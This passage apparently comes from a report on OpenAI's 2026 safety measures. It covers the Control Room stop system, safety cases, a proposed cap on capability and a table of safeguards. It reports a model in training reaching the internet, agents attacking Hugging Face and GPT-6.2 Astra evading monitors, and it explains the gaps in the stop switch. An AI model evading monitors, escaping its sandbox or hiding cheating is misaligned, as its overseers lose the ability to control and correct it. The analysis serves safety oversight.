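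OpenAI's plan therefore combines the two views. Monitoring and sandboxing can limit harm from agents whatever went wrong in training, while customer checks and classifiers for biological weapons deal with people who want to do harm. The plan is least complete for manipulation of the public, because none of the four layers can be used to determine what a fair political argument is. For self-improvement, the plan mainly adds a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each new stage, which makes the company less likely to rely on an old assessment.

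### Control Room

The general safeguard on which OpenAI has published the most detail is Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026. It is a central system that can stop a research job by preventing the model from producing any more output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and Control Room gives it an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model.
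3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it.

Stopping can take up to 35 seconds after the order because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. It put the stop in the software that runs the models because researchers write many different programs and change them often, and a stop built into each program could fail wherever a programmer was careless.

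Control Room also fails closed, which means that the models stop if the service breaks down. If it were down 0.1% of the time, OpenAI would lose almost nine hours of research a year. A system that failed open would instead let the models run for those hours without a working stop. According to The Insider, OpenAI already applied the fail-closed rule to research on its most advanced models in November and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

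A stop system shortens only the last part of the response. When a model in training reached the internet in September, a person was soon reviewing the alert, but the work continued for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a switch that works in 35 seconds would have saved very little time. OpenAI now also stops work automatically when a monitoring model detects that a model has reached the internet, and the monitoring model can send the order to Control Room itself. This removes the wait for a person but also stops some harmless jobs.

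Like any off switch, Control Room can't undo what a model has already done. A program that an agent started earlier might also keep running after the model has stopped. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has other ways to take down the models it offers to customers. None of these methods works on a stolen copy of a model.

Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described making AI safety cases as rigorous as those as a goal to work towards, and acknowledged that this is hard. An approved safety case in November may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the name suggests.

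### The promised new framework

OpenAI was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It does not appear to have published one by the end of November. None of the nine publications listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November is a new framework. The company still used the High threshold from 2025 when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

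The four layers and Control Room cover some of what a new version of the framework would need to include, but they don't replace it. They describe how OpenAI protects its models, whereas the framework determines when a model is too dangerous to release or keep developing. The difference matters for research models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule about what must happen before release would not have stopped them. In September, OpenAI said that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, and that it was working on a framework for this. Until OpenAI publishes that framework, outsiders can't tell what evidence would be enough or who has the authority to reject it.

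### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a much broader safeguard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence (usually defined as AI that far surpasses people in almost every field) may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

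Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. This is close to treating the risks as one control problem, since it makes human oversight a requirement separate from good behaviour. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

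They also want the limits to apply to every leading developer. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were taking similar precautions, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would let a careful company slow down without falling behind its competitors. The proposal therefore addresses two possible common causes: overseers who don't understand their systems, and competition that leaves them no time to learn.

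#### Measuring the limit

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads N words and gives the word that actually comes next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring they need before each threshold.

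Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and that the score misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The score also describes a single model, although 10,000 copies working together can do things that one cannot. Outsiders cannot verify the scores that OpenAI has published, because the company calculated them with internal code.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of how easy a model is to monitor, because two models may predict text equally well while only one writes down its plans. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, and a limit based on perplexity might not have detected this. It would be safer to test directly how much misbehaviour the monitors catch, and to use perplexity only as an early sign that it is time to test again.

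#### Objections to the proposal

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about limits that developers can raise as their confidence grows, since these don't really constrain them. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more substantial, because a company could fail it. For example, if a company's monitors caught only half of the sabotage in a trial, the company would have to stop at the threshold until the monitors improved.

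That depends on rules that don't exist yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but don't explain how society would decide.

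In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four safety organisations would work as assessors inside the company. Altman had promised in September that such people would have "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors with so little access might confirm a test result, but they would struggle to find out what the company had chosen not to test.

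A law could answer some of Constantin's questions by naming an inspector and setting penalties. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Such delays show that companies can slow down without a shared limit, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide alone when to resume.

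Limiting how capable a model is also differs from limiting how fast its capability grows. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control with the help of AI monitors. Mowshowitz objects that the plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or implement one. OpenAI's proposal has a similar problem, because a company could reach a threshold very quickly and then have to build monitors for a model it has hardly had time to study. A limit on growth would give assessors more time, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a model from eventually becoming impossible to oversee.

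The proposed limit would help most with self-improvement, because developers would have to stop and test their models before the models improved further. It would also keep agents from becoming too capable for their overseers to follow. But it would do little about misuse of models that already exist. The hackers who attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 didn't need anything close to superintelligence, and neither does a fraudster who writes to pensioners. AI can already out-persuade human experts in written conversations, and a limit set well above today's models would leave that ability in place.

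### Safeguards compared by risk

Nobody has measured most of these safeguards against all four risks, so the entries in the table below are judgements based on the available experiments and incidents. "Harms" means the safeguard can make the risk worse, not that it always does. Monitoring with a stop system comes closest to helping with all four risks, but only under certain conditions.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Manipulation | Self-improvement | Long-horizon autonomy |
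|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow their users' intentions | Harms: misusers get a more reliable tool. | Helps against deceptive agents, but does nothing about propagandists. | Helps: models have fewer faults to pass on. | Helps. |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Helps, unless misusers can retrain the model. | Helps against some propagandists. | Does nothing about outdated tests. | Helps if agents also refuse harmful steps of their own. |
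| Sandboxing | Does nothing if the misuser supplies the tools and access. | Helps protect outsiders from agents, but not a chatbot's own users. | Helps contain models until staff have tested them. | Helps. |
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions | Helps. | Does nothing about persuasion that looks harmless. | Does nothing about outdated tests. | Helps if they check actions as well as requests. |
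| Monitoring with a stop system | Helps on the developer's own servers. | Helps if the monitor does not rely on the model's account. | Helps until the monitor goes out of date. | Helps if the stop comes before the harm. |
| Checks on customers' identities | Helps. | Helps against some propagandists. | Does nothing. | Does nothing. |
| More frequent checks by the user | Harms: misusers can keep their operations on course. | Helps if the checks don't depend on the model's explanations. | Does nothing if the checks are out of date. | Helps with harm that builds up slowly. |
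| Penalising only the cheating that tests detect | Does nothing. | Harms: models may learn to hide deception. | Harms: successors may inherit the habit. | Harms: agents may learn to cheat less visibly. |
| New tests after each set gain in capability | Helps show when a model needs stronger protection. | Helps if the tests measure persuasion and deception. | Helps. | Helps if the tests include long tasks. |
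| Better security at possible targets | Helps against cyberattacks. | Does nothing. | Does nothing. | Helps against agents that break out. |
| A limit on capability relative to people | Does nothing about existing models. | Helps keep future models from outwitting their overseers. | Helps. | Helps keep agents within what people can oversee. |
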